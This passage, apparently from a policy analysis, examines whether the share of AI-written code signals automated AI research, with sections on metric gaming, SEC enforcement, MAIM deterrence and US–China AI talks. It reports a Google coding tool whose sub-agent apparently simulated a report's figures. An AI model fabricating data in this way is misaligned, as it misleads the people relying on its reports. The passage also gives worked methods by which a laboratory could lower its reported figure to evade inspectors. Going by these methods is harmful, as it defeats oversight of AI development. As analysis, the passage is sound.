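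People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, though, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. With a clear score, an agent can try something, check whether the score went up, and try again hundreds of times. Much of AI research has no such score, and a researcher often has to judge whether a result is interesting, or even real.

Suppose agents do all the engineering for a research question that has no clear score, and the researchers reject the answer because the experiments tested the wrong thing. The project would still count as 100% automated by its share of AI-written code, because that share doesn't measure the agents' failure of judgement.

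Some evidence suggests that Claude's judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, and asked various Claude models to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their proposals with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, although it also relies on one Claude model grading others.

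In reply to people who think that choosing problems is the part that matters, Anthropic argues that great ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this work. Even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them while Claude did everything else, and each person would direct far more research than before.

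If this is right, the code share is a better indicator than it looks, because writing and fixing code is a large part of the routine work. But Anthropic estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, and under Amdahl's law the possible speedup depends heavily on that estimate. Making everything else instant would speed researchers up 20-fold if setting direction takes 5% of their time, but only fourfold if it takes 25%. Limited computing power would probably keep the speedup below either figure.

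### What a low share can rule out

In fully automated AI research, people write none of the code, so nearly all of it must come from AI. If people at a laboratory still write half of its research code, the laboratory hasn't fully automated its research. This is the best argument for the code share as an indicator, and it doesn't depend on estimates of productivity or on how good AI's ideas are. If Greenblatt was right that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025, the company was well short of full automation at the time.

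The argument holds only if the count is honest and covers the right code. A firm that also builds ordinary software could have a low overall share even if its research group were completely automated. If it merged 900 lines of product code, 30% of them written by AI, and 100 lines of research code, all written by AI, its overall share would be 37%. Google's company-wide figures could mislead in this way. A low share for DeepMind's research code alone would be much stronger evidence against full automation.

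A low share also can't rule out that AI is speeding up research enough to worry a government. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. If states set their threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, a laboratory might cross it while people were still writing a fair amount of the code.

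A high share of AI-written code does not show that research is fully automated, because AI can write all the code at very different levels of autonomy. It could write every line at AL3, with a person directing each step, and it would also write every line at AL5, with nobody involved. Full automation does require a share of 100%, allowing for a few lines from other software.

### Why the figure stopped distinguishing laboratories

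The more common a high share of AI-written code is among laboratories that have not automated their research, the less a government can infer from it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain laboratory has fully automated its research in secret, and then learns that AI writes more than 90% of the laboratory's code. If only one in twenty laboratories without automated research had a share that high, the government should raise its estimate to about 51%. If four in five did, the estimate should rise only to about 6%. These proportions are invented, but high shares have clearly become more common among leading laboratories. A share of 90% would have been astonishing in 2024, but by late 2026 it was to be expected of a company that uses its own coding agent heavily.

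AI was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2026, so that share can rise by less than ten points, however much more of the research is automated. If Claude came to lead 80% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from 26%, the code share might rise from 92% to 97%. Another laboratory could report the same 97% with people closely directing every task.

Pistillo and colleagues think that other measures of how much work AI does, such as the total volume of code and the number of agent-workdays, have the same weakness. These measures have no upper limit, but agents can produce so much so quickly that comparing them with people stops being informative. For its mathematical work on the Navier–Stokes equations, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens (fragments of text). Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full time would need roughly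 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them. AI's share of the text would have been practically 100% even if people had supplied all the ideas.

The code share might still be useful if readers track the lines that AI didn't write. When AI's share rises from 90% to 99%, this remainder shrinks by nine tenths, and the last code that people insist on writing themselves could be the most important. But the remainder also contains the counting errors. At Anthropic, it includes lines generated by other software and lines by Claude that the attribution system missed. If these make up 5% of all lines, the company will report 95% even when its staff have stopped writing code altogether. It could report the same 95% if the errors were smaller and people still wrote a few percent of the lines.

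## How could a company raise or lower the figure without changing the work?

Anthropic's attribution system misses some of Claude's lines by accident. A company could also change its code share on purpose, and it has more reason to do so the more people care about the number. This is the problem behind Goodhart's law, which Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, states as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A code share is informative only if it tends to rise when AI does more of the work, and people who gain from a high share will look for easier ways to raise it.

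Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines of code in a month, AI wrote 600 of them, and the manager wants to report 80% instead of 60%. If other software generated 250 of the lines, she could choose a more favourable definition by leaving those out of the total, which gives 600 out of 750, or 80%. She could change what people do by having an agent write another 1,000 lines of unneeded tests, which gives 1,600 out of 2,000, also 80%. She could also measure 60% and falsely report 80%.

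Only the last of these is a lie. If she published her counting rule, readers could see what she had done in the first case. But even a careful auditor would accept the figure raised by needless tests, because AI did write 80% of the lines.

Choosing a favourable definition may not feel like manipulation, because someone who gives a number before the method is settled has to pick a rule, and will probably pick one that suits them. In October 2025 Cherny told the American radio network NPR that Claude Code wrote most of Anthropic's code, but he declined to give a percentage. According to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), he said the company was "still working on the science" of a precise number. That same month, Amodei defended the 90% figure to Benioff.

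### Targets and leaderboards

Meta has set internal targets for the share of code written with AI. In late 2025, the company wanted agents to support 55% of code changes in its central product teams, according to a People Matters report on documents that Business Insider obtained. For the first half of 2026, it expected 65% of engineers in the organisation behind Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger to write more than 75% of their code using AI tools. The Scalable Machine Learning division, which builds AI infrastructure and so is probably closer to AI research, had targets of 50% to 80%.

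The organisation can meet the 65% target with AI involved in only about 49% of its code, assuming all engineers commit the same amount and the other 35% never use AI. Engineers also only have to use AI in writing the code, so accepting autocomplete suggestions might be enough. In Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI*, a senior engineering manager says of the machine learning division's target, "We are not tracking this via metrics". This gives staff less reason to game the target, but a later claim that the division had met it would rest on impressions.

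Some Google engineers have specific AI goals that will count in their performance reviews, according to MobileSyrup's *AI is generating most of Google’s code* (2026). People Matters reports that managers have told some non-technical staff to expect the same.

People respond to pressure to use AI. Michigan Public's article describes engineers who felt they had to keep their superiors happy by making up work that purported to use AI. It also mentions a San Francisco start-up that fired two engineers for not using an AI coding tool enough. In *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, one developer told 404 Media that the quality of the output mattered less than "our willingness to participate". These anecdotes don't show how much of any company's share of AI-written code comes from people trying to look busy with AI.

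The best-documented gaming involves the number of tokens staff use. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked the 250 heaviest users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The top user used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which Munis estimates could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

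Amazon had a similar leaderboard, KiroRank. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) describes an employee who deliberately climbed it after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. Staff could automate prompts unrelated to their jobs, and this employee called doing so the most fun they'd had at work. Amazon replied that KiroRank was an unofficial beta project and that the company doesn't treat AI usage as a performance metric. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless individual managers were ignoring the policy, as another employee suggests in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. The article also reports that Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

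None of these reports shows anybody inflating a code share. Merged code is also harder to inflate than tokens, since a person normally has to approve it. But that protection weakens as AI takes over reviewing, which happened at the company that He and colleagues studied.

The targets have some merit. DORA, a research programme on how software teams perform, points out that a leaderboard is a fairly low-stakes way to get hesitant developers to try new tools, and that a team can't benefit from tools it doesn't use. Some of the increase under a target will therefore be real, but an outsider can't tell how much.

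### Google's engineers and the 75%

A month after Pichai announced that AI was generating 75% of Google's new code, employees were complaining about the tools on an internal message board and to 404 Media. One said AI had relieved the pressure on writing code, but everything else had become the bottleneck, including testing, build times and human review. He understood the push to automate part of his team's work, but felt pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", meaning claims about how much longer a project would have taken without AI. He said he could easily have AI generate 100 tasks, but finishing the job still needed a person and took as long as ever.

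404 Media also saw a meme from the message board, with more than 400 upvotes, in which an employee asks Jetski, Google's internal coding tool, where the figures in a report came from. Jetski replies that a sub-agent simulated them. If staff compile usage statistics with tools like this, a company could unintentionally publish a false number.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company encourages engineers to criticise its internal tools, and that people remain involved in the process. Memes and accounts from a few anonymous employees can't show what is typical at Google, particularly because people tend to post memes when they're annoyed.

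These accounts also don't contradict the 75%. AI could well be drafting three quarters of the code while review and testing take as long as before. The complaint about inflated metrics is mostly about claims of speed, and Pichai made one in the same announcement. TechSpot quotes him saying that agents and engineers together had finished a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have done a year earlier. That comparison depends on a guess about how long the job would otherwise have taken. A code share is harder to inflate in this respect because it counts lines that exist.

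### When a high figure brings trouble

Nearly all the pressure now is to raise the figure, because a high share pleases investors and managers. That could change quickly, as it did for tokens. In spring 2026 executives were praising heavy token use as the mark of a good employee. By late July companies were cutting back because costs had risen without a matching rise in productivity, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). Amazon had already closed KiroRank on 29 May (Fortune, 2026), and heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that a senior vice president asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Microsoft cracked down over the summer, and *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (Landymore, 2026) describes one employee who reportedly spent that amount in 28 days.

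Inspection or regulation could cost a company far more than tokens do. A company would prefer a low figure if a government decided to inspect any laboratory where AI writes more than half the code, or if the company's managers feared that a rival state would treat a high share as a reason to act. Its easiest option would be to stop publishing the figure, since these disclosures are voluntary. If it had to report one, it could use the same methods as before to lower it.

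Suppose the laboratory merges 10,000 lines in a month:

| Where the lines came from | Lines | Counted as AI for investors | Counted as AI for the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, and nobody changed them | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Agent draft that an engineer edited | 2,700 | 2,700 | 0 |
| Accepted autocomplete | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Typed by people | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated by other software | 1,000 | Left out of the total | 0 |
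| **Code share** | | **8,100 of 9,000 = 90%** | **4,500 of 10,000 = 45%** |

The company can defend both figures. Investors want to know how widely its staff use AI, so it makes sense to count all the code that AI helped to write and to exclude from the total any files that no person would have written. The inspector wants to know how much AI does without people, so it makes sense to leave edited drafts and autocomplete out of the AI count and to include all 10,000 lines in the total. Anthropic has used both kinds of total, so neither would look unusual.

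The company could lower the figure further by having its engineers edit or retype the agent's code. Under the inspector's rule an edited line no longer counts, so renaming a few variables might be enough. If a line averages 40 characters and someone types 200 characters a minute, retyping all 4,500 lines would take 15 hours, or about two working days of work shared across the whole laboratory. The share would then be zero, although an AI had worked out all of those lines. If the inspector relied on the labels that some agents add to their commits, removing the labels would have the same effect without any retyping.

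The company could also change the figure by moving work outside the count. Suppose one research team produced 3,000 of the 10,000 lines, including 2,500 of the untouched agent lines. Moving that team to a subsidiary that isn't counted would lower the share from 45% to 29% (2,000 of the remaining 7,000 lines). Running more experiments from unmerged scripts would also take code out of the count.

Changing the figure's definition is less risky than ordering engineers to retype finished code. Hundreds of engineers would notice such an order, and most would guess the reason, whereas a handful of people can choose a new definition without affecting anyone's daily work.

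### The penalties for overstating automation

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, is the main legal restraint on exaggeration in the United States. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had claimed to use AI in ways they didn't. Together they paid $400,000 (Carrier Management, 2024), a very small sum compared with what an AI company can raise.

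A case about a drive-through ordering system is a closer parallel to the code share. Presto Automation told investors that its product, Presto Voice, completed more than 95% of orders with "non-intervention". The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that this rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. It left out workers in the Philippines and India, who entered every order in the first version built on Presto's own technology. The figure was too high even by Presto's rule, since the company later disclosed an average of 85% for restaurants using that technology.

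Presto relied mainly on a definition it hadn't disclosed, and the SEC found its statements misleading. An analyst who covered the company had assumed, as most people would, that "non-intervention" meant no human involvement. The SEC didn't have to prove that Presto meant to deceive anyone, because the provision it used requires only negligence. So a company that told investors "AI writes 90% of our code", without saying that this included any code AI had touched, might be taking a legal risk.

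I doubt the risk is large, though. The natural reading of Presto's claim about its own technology was above 95%, but the true figure was close to zero for most of the period. Its executives had also written to each other that the terms were misleading. People don't all agree on what "written by AI" means, so a company could argue that 90% and 45% are both honest answers. A footnote explaining the counting rule would protect it further. Securities law also hardly applies when a company raises its share by having agents write needless tests, unless it then claims that the tests made it more productive.

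Inventing the figure outright is more dangerous, because it can lead to fraud charges. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. He had raised more than $40 million for the app, which supposedly used AI to complete purchases. The real automation rate was "effectively zero percent", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, and hundreds of contractors allegedly made the purchases by hand. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, reports that the SEC's parallel complaint also accuses him of claiming rates above 90% and keeping engineers on standby to complete test purchases during demonstrations. These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent.

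Nate was a private start-up, so a company can face such charges without being publicly listed. The penalties are hard to predict. *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, contrasts the criminal charges over Nate with the settlement four months earlier, apparently Presto's, which involved similar conduct but no financial penalty. Mayme Donohue, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, expects the SEC to keep pursuing exaggerated AI claims and says its staff have been questioning companies about what they disclose.

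### Leaks and former employees

Companies also have to worry about leaks from their own staff. The documents on Meta's targets reached Business Insider, and the memes reached 404 Media without Google's permission. But these leaks revealed targets and complaints rather than a company's actual count, which few people are likely to see. An engineer knows how her own team works, but the company can always say that her team is unusual.

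Staff who know the real number may not make it public. Several senior Presto executives raised concerns internally, but the company corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed Nate's automation rate and told people the data was a trade secret. An AI laboratory could truthfully say the same of its own data. Nondisclosure agreements can keep employees quiet even after they leave. A leak can also leave outsiders with less information, as when the Meta employee took down Claudeonomics two days after the press reported on it.

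### Who would object to a figure that is too low?

Delphia, Global Predictions, Presto and Nate were all accused of claiming too much. The provision that the SEC used against Presto forbids a company to obtain money or property through a misleading statement when it sells securities. A laboratory doesn't get money from investors by giving an inspector a low figure. Shareholders might have a case if the company hid from them how automated its research was and a regulator then shut part of it down, because the company would have concealed a serious risk. That would be a new kind of claim, and shareholders could bring it only after the damage was done.

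American law also makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a federal agency. That would cover an invented number, but probably not a figure of 45% calculated under a rule the company had disclosed. Nor would it help a foreign government that had only the company's public statements to go on. Staff could still leak, and journalists would be eager to report an order to retype code.

The 90% figure the company gave investors may be the best check on the 45% figure, because an inspector can ask the company to explain the difference line by line. But this works only while the company still publishes the higher figure, and a company that expected inspections would have a reason to stop publishing it before they began.

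## Could governments use the figure as a signal in talks about a threshold?

A foreign government can't make an American laboratory explain its figures in detail. It has to rely on public statements, its spies, and whatever the US government chooses to pass on. How useful the share of code written by AI would be depends on what the foreign government plans to do with it, which could range from sabotaging the laboratory to recording the figure to compare with next year's.

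### Deterrence by sabotage

The proposal with the highest stakes is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. It considers what would happen if one state alone were close to having superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. That state might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would have good reason to disable the project first. If every state can foresee this, a bid for dominance looks much less attractive. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. But a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state would strike while its rival's project was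 still under way.

The attacks would form an escalation ladder, starting with covert sabotage and moving up through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the other side a chance to back down.

States also need to know what would start the climb. The main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines, quoting the original paper, as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D." A government watching for this would want to measure how far a rival has moved from assisted to automated research, and the share of code written by AI is one of the few public figures that seem to measure this.

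Many critics doubt that a state could detect a rival crossing such a threshold. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute lists this among the first and most obvious limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons. It is also Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He thinks chips, data centres and computing power are unreliable proxies for progress, and points out that American officials were surprised in January 2025 by DeepSeek's R1 model, whose developers had used far less infrastructure than their American competitors.

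Arnold describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's AI progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late. He also expects states to spread false information to make their own progress look slower, since rivals are less likely to sabotage a state that seems to be behind.

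The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, has a more basic objection to the choice of line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that by the time a laboratory has deployed automated researchers, its rivals have almost no margin for error. Laboratories also reach that point gradually, and no single step, such as a rise in the code share from 80% to 81%, seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

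Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without a policy of deterrence. They also deny that deterrence requires a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive an attack would have to be. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it through talks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals time to intervene.

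The visibility problem would exist anyway, but the argument about vague lines deals with only part of the objection. A vague threat may make a rival cautious, but the state making it still has to find out what the rival is doing. Mistakes could also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if laboratories become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes.

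Two essays from RAND, an American policy research organisation, suggest ways to rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and assurance, along with resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough can wait for better evidence, so it has less reason to act on a figure as ambiguous as the share of code written by AI.

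### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The official talks between the United States and China are much more modest. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

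When Xi visited Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that these are separate provisions. The White House didn't specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

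The United States and China have had difficulty agreeing even on a name for the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The ministry's spokesman went on calling the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Given this difference, the two governments would probably need a long time to agree on what "written by AI" means.

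In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects the channel to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the US or China. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would include accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research, which is the closest any expert in the article comes to discussing research automation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

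On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

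Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* notes that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day. Trump also told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

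No government seems to have proposed the code share as a measure, in these talks or anywhere else. The public accounts don't mention a threshold for research automation. Both governments have endorsed human control of AI, so a measure of how far people still direct AI research would suit their agenda better than the code share.

### What a rival can learn from a claim made to investors

Most figures a foreign government might use come from executives talking to investors or customers. Much of this is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. As their interests diverge, the speaker can credibly convey only broader categories, and eventually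 nothing.

In an example of their model, a laboratory's research is equally likely to be at any level of automation from 0% to 100%. Investors want an accurate estimate of that level, while the laboratory wants their estimate to be 10 points too high. It can't credibly give an exact number, because it would want to add 10. But it can credibly say whether the level is below or above 30%. Investors would then estimate 15% in the first case and 65% in the second. A laboratory at exactly 30% wants them to believe 40%, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Below 30% it prefers the lower estimate and above 30% the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. If the laboratory wanted the estimate to be 25 or more points too high, no message would be credible.

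A company about to sell shares may want to look as advanced as possible. In that case, the model predicts that any claims it can make without a penalty for lying will be worthless, so investors should rely only on claims that carry such a penalty, such as those in a prospectus.

Foreign governments can also see the figures that companies give investors, and the companies probably weren't trying to mislead those governments. A low figure would be quite believable, because a company that understated its figure to look harmless to a rival state would also look backward to its own shareholders. This holds only as long as companies care more about investors than about foreign governments. If a high figure could bring sabotage or inspections, reporting a low one would no longer be against the company's interest, and the low figure would be less believable.

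Governments have long needed ways to convince rivals who expect them to bluff. James Fearon distinguishes two in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Either can work as a costly signal, because a leader who was bluffing would be unwilling to bear the expense or risk the embarrassment.

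A company that is far from automating its research can claim that AI writes 90% of its code as easily as one that is close. By contrast, a public promise that a person will direct every experiment would be easy to keep for a laboratory that already works that way, but would require a large sacrifice from one whose agents run a research programme overnight. If employees could expose a breach, a rival government could learn something from the promise. Anthropic commits itself a little when it puts a figure in its prospectus, but the people who could punish it for a false one are its shareholders, whose concerns differ from the Chinese government's.

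Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. A government would face that risk if it publicly promised to act when a rival's laboratory reported that AI wrote 90% of its code. It might still feel obliged to act after discovering that the laboratory had only changed its counting rule.

Silence can be informative too. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) considers a seller who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them. Buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding something bad, which pushes all but the worst sellers to disclose what they know.

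In a simple example, AI writes 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the code at five laboratories. An inspector can check any figure they publish, and he finds low figures reassuring. If he assumes that a laboratory that publishes nothing has the average share of 60%, the laboratories at 20% and 40% will publish. The remaining three average 80%, so the one at 60% publishes too. The last two average 90%, so the one at 80% publishes, and the inspector can conclude that the remaining laboratory is at 100%.

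Governments can't use the code share as a signal at present because outsiders can't check the figures. Investors and rival governments also disagree about what counts as good news, so they may interpret a company's silence differently. Investors may suspect that the share is embarrassingly low, while a rival government may suspect that it is alarmingly high. Some companies may never have measured it. The American government therefore can't conclude much from a Chinese laboratory's silence. Even a published figure is harder to interpret when the firm might be speaking for the state, and Arnold notes that leading Chinese firms have close ties to their government.

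### How far should a claim change a government's mind?

Some invented numbers can show how much evidence a claim provides. A government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival laboratory is near full automation. It expects 95% of laboratories near full automation, and 60% of the others, to claim that AI writes at least 90% of their code. It expects 2% of laboratories near full automation, and 20% of the others, to claim a share below 50%. It expects the rest to claim something in between.

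If 200 of 2,000 imaginary laboratories are near full automation and all 2,000 report honestly, 190 of those 200 and 1,080 of the other 1,800 claim a share of 90% or more. Only 190 of the 1,270 laboratories making the claim, or 15%, are therefore near full automation. The claim raises the government's estimate only from 10% to 15%, because high shares are now common at leading laboratories.

A claim below 50% is much more informative. Only 4 of the laboratories near the threshold would make one, compared with 360 of the others, so the government's estimate of the probability that the laboratory is near the threshold falls to about 1%.

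But suppose half of the laboratories near the threshold hide this by claiming that AI writes less than 50% of their code, while the other half still report honestly.

| Claimed code share | Near full automation | Not near | Chance that the laboratory is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone is honest** | | | |
| 90% or more | 190 | 1,080 | 15% |
| 50% to 90% | 6 | 360 | 2% |
| Below 50% | 4 | 360 | 1% |
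| **Half of those that are near conceal it** | | | |
| 90% or more | 95 | 1,080 | 8% |
| 50% to 90% | 3 | 360 | 1% |
| Below 50% | 102 | 360 | 22% |

A low claim now raises the estimate from 10% to 22%, and a high claim lowers it to 8%, so the government should worry most about the laboratories that appear least automated. A low claim stops being reassuring even if only about 18% of the laboratories near the threshold hide that they are near it, because they then make low claims as often as the others do.

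The government doesn't know the rate of concealment, and its own policy affects that rate. The half of the table that assumes honest reporting may be roughly right if only the company's investors pay attention to the figure, but the half that assumes concealment becomes more realistic if a high figure can lead to an attack.

A weak signal can still help when combined with others. Suppose a government also has an intelligence report that is five times as likely if the laboratory is near full automation as if it isn't. The report alone would raise the government's estimate that the laboratory is near full automation from 10% to 36%. The report and an honest claim of 90% or more would together raise it to 47%. This assumes that the two are independent, which they wouldn't be if the report's source had copied the number from the company's internal dashboard.

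### As a trigger for action

The riskiest use would be to treat some share, say 90%, as the point at which a state begins to escalate against a rival. A false alarm could lead the state to attack a laboratory that was only using coding agents heavily, and the rival could then retaliate. A missed alarm could let a rival automate its research first and, if Hendrycks and his colleagues are right about the consequences, gain a lasting advantage over everyone else.

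If all laboratories reported honestly, 1,080 of the 1,270 alarms in the example (85%) would be false. If half of the relevant laboratories concealed their true figures, 92% of the alarms would be false, and the government would miss 105 of the 200 laboratories it was looking for.

A government that fears a miss far more than a mistaken attack might accept many false alarms. It should act if

(chance that the laboratory is near) × (cost of missing it) > (chance that it isn't) × (cost of acting by mistake)

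At 10%, this means attacking if a miss would be more than nine times as bad as a mistaken attack. At 15%, the miss would only have to be more than 5.7 times as bad. So an honest claim of 90% changes the decision only if the government puts the ratio between 5.7 and 9. At a ratio of 20, the government would already have attacked without the claim, and at a ratio of 3 it would hold back despite the claim.

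If governments had agreed on a trigger at 90%, Cherny's claim on X about Anthropic might have set it off in January 2026, although Claude still led almost none of the company's AI R&D a month later. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND critique of MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. A government seems unlikely to bomb a data centre over a post on X, but a frightened one might treat the post as confirmation of something it already believed.

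The best argument for using the figure as a trigger is that everyone can see it. A state that acts on secret intelligence can't easily show its allies or its rival why it acted. With a public number, laboratories would also know in advance what to avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja consider precise red lines a useful tool of deterrence, and they reject "AGI" as a threshold because it is too vacuous to shape a rival's expectations.

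A company can get below a threshold of 90% AI-written code by changing what it counts, even though the threshold sounds far more precise than AGI. Its government would then avoid the threatened punishment without slowing the research at all. MIRI's preferred thresholds, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, are much harder to evade by redefinition. They would stop a lot of useful AI development along with the dangerous kind, but for a state determined to have a trigger, they are clearly better than the code share.

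### As a reason to consult

Two governments could instead agree that when a laboratory in one country reports a share above some level, the other government may ask for a meeting. A false alarm would waste officials' time and perhaps reveal some commercial information. Missing a real warning would delay a conversation that might have prevented a crisis, although the governments could still talk for other reasons.

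Failing to consult a laboratory's government in time would be so much worse than holding an unnecessary meeting that the figure hardly affects whether a meeting is worthwhile. If it would be 100 times as bad, a government should want a meeting whenever it puts the chance that one is needed above about 1%. A government that already puts the chance at 10% should ask for a meeting even without the figure.

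The figure could help governments decide when to talk. Asking a rival whether it has automated its AI research sounds like an accusation, and the answer may depend on relations at the time. If both sides agree in advance to meet when the figure reaches a certain level, neither has to explain why it is asking. Officials could then ask about what the figure leaves out, such as who chooses the experiments and whether anybody reads the results before the agents act on them. This is the strongest case for using the figure as a prompt, and it holds even if the figure is a poor measure.

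Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by the end of November, and a fourth meeting was expected in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments have plenty of occasions to talk about AI while relations are good. An agreed signal to hold talks would matter more if relations soured, but it might then be the first thing that one side stopped honouring.

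Using 90% as the prompt for a meeting would also work only once for each laboratory. Anthropic has already passed that level, so a meeting in autumn 2026 would have been the last one its figure prompted, however much the company's research changed afterwards. If American companies kept publishing their figures while Chinese companies did not, nearly all the questions would go to Washington, and China would have an incentive to keep it that way.

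The incident channel would be the wrong place for such a prompt, because a high code share isn't an emergency and regular notices about it could make officials slower to react to a real emergency. The dialogue on risks and benefits would suit the prompt better, particularly if the two countries exchange testing methods there, as Bessent expects. Triolo warns that how long the incident channel lasts depends on how it protects sensitive information, and the same is probably true of any talks about how laboratories work.

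### As a voluntary declaration

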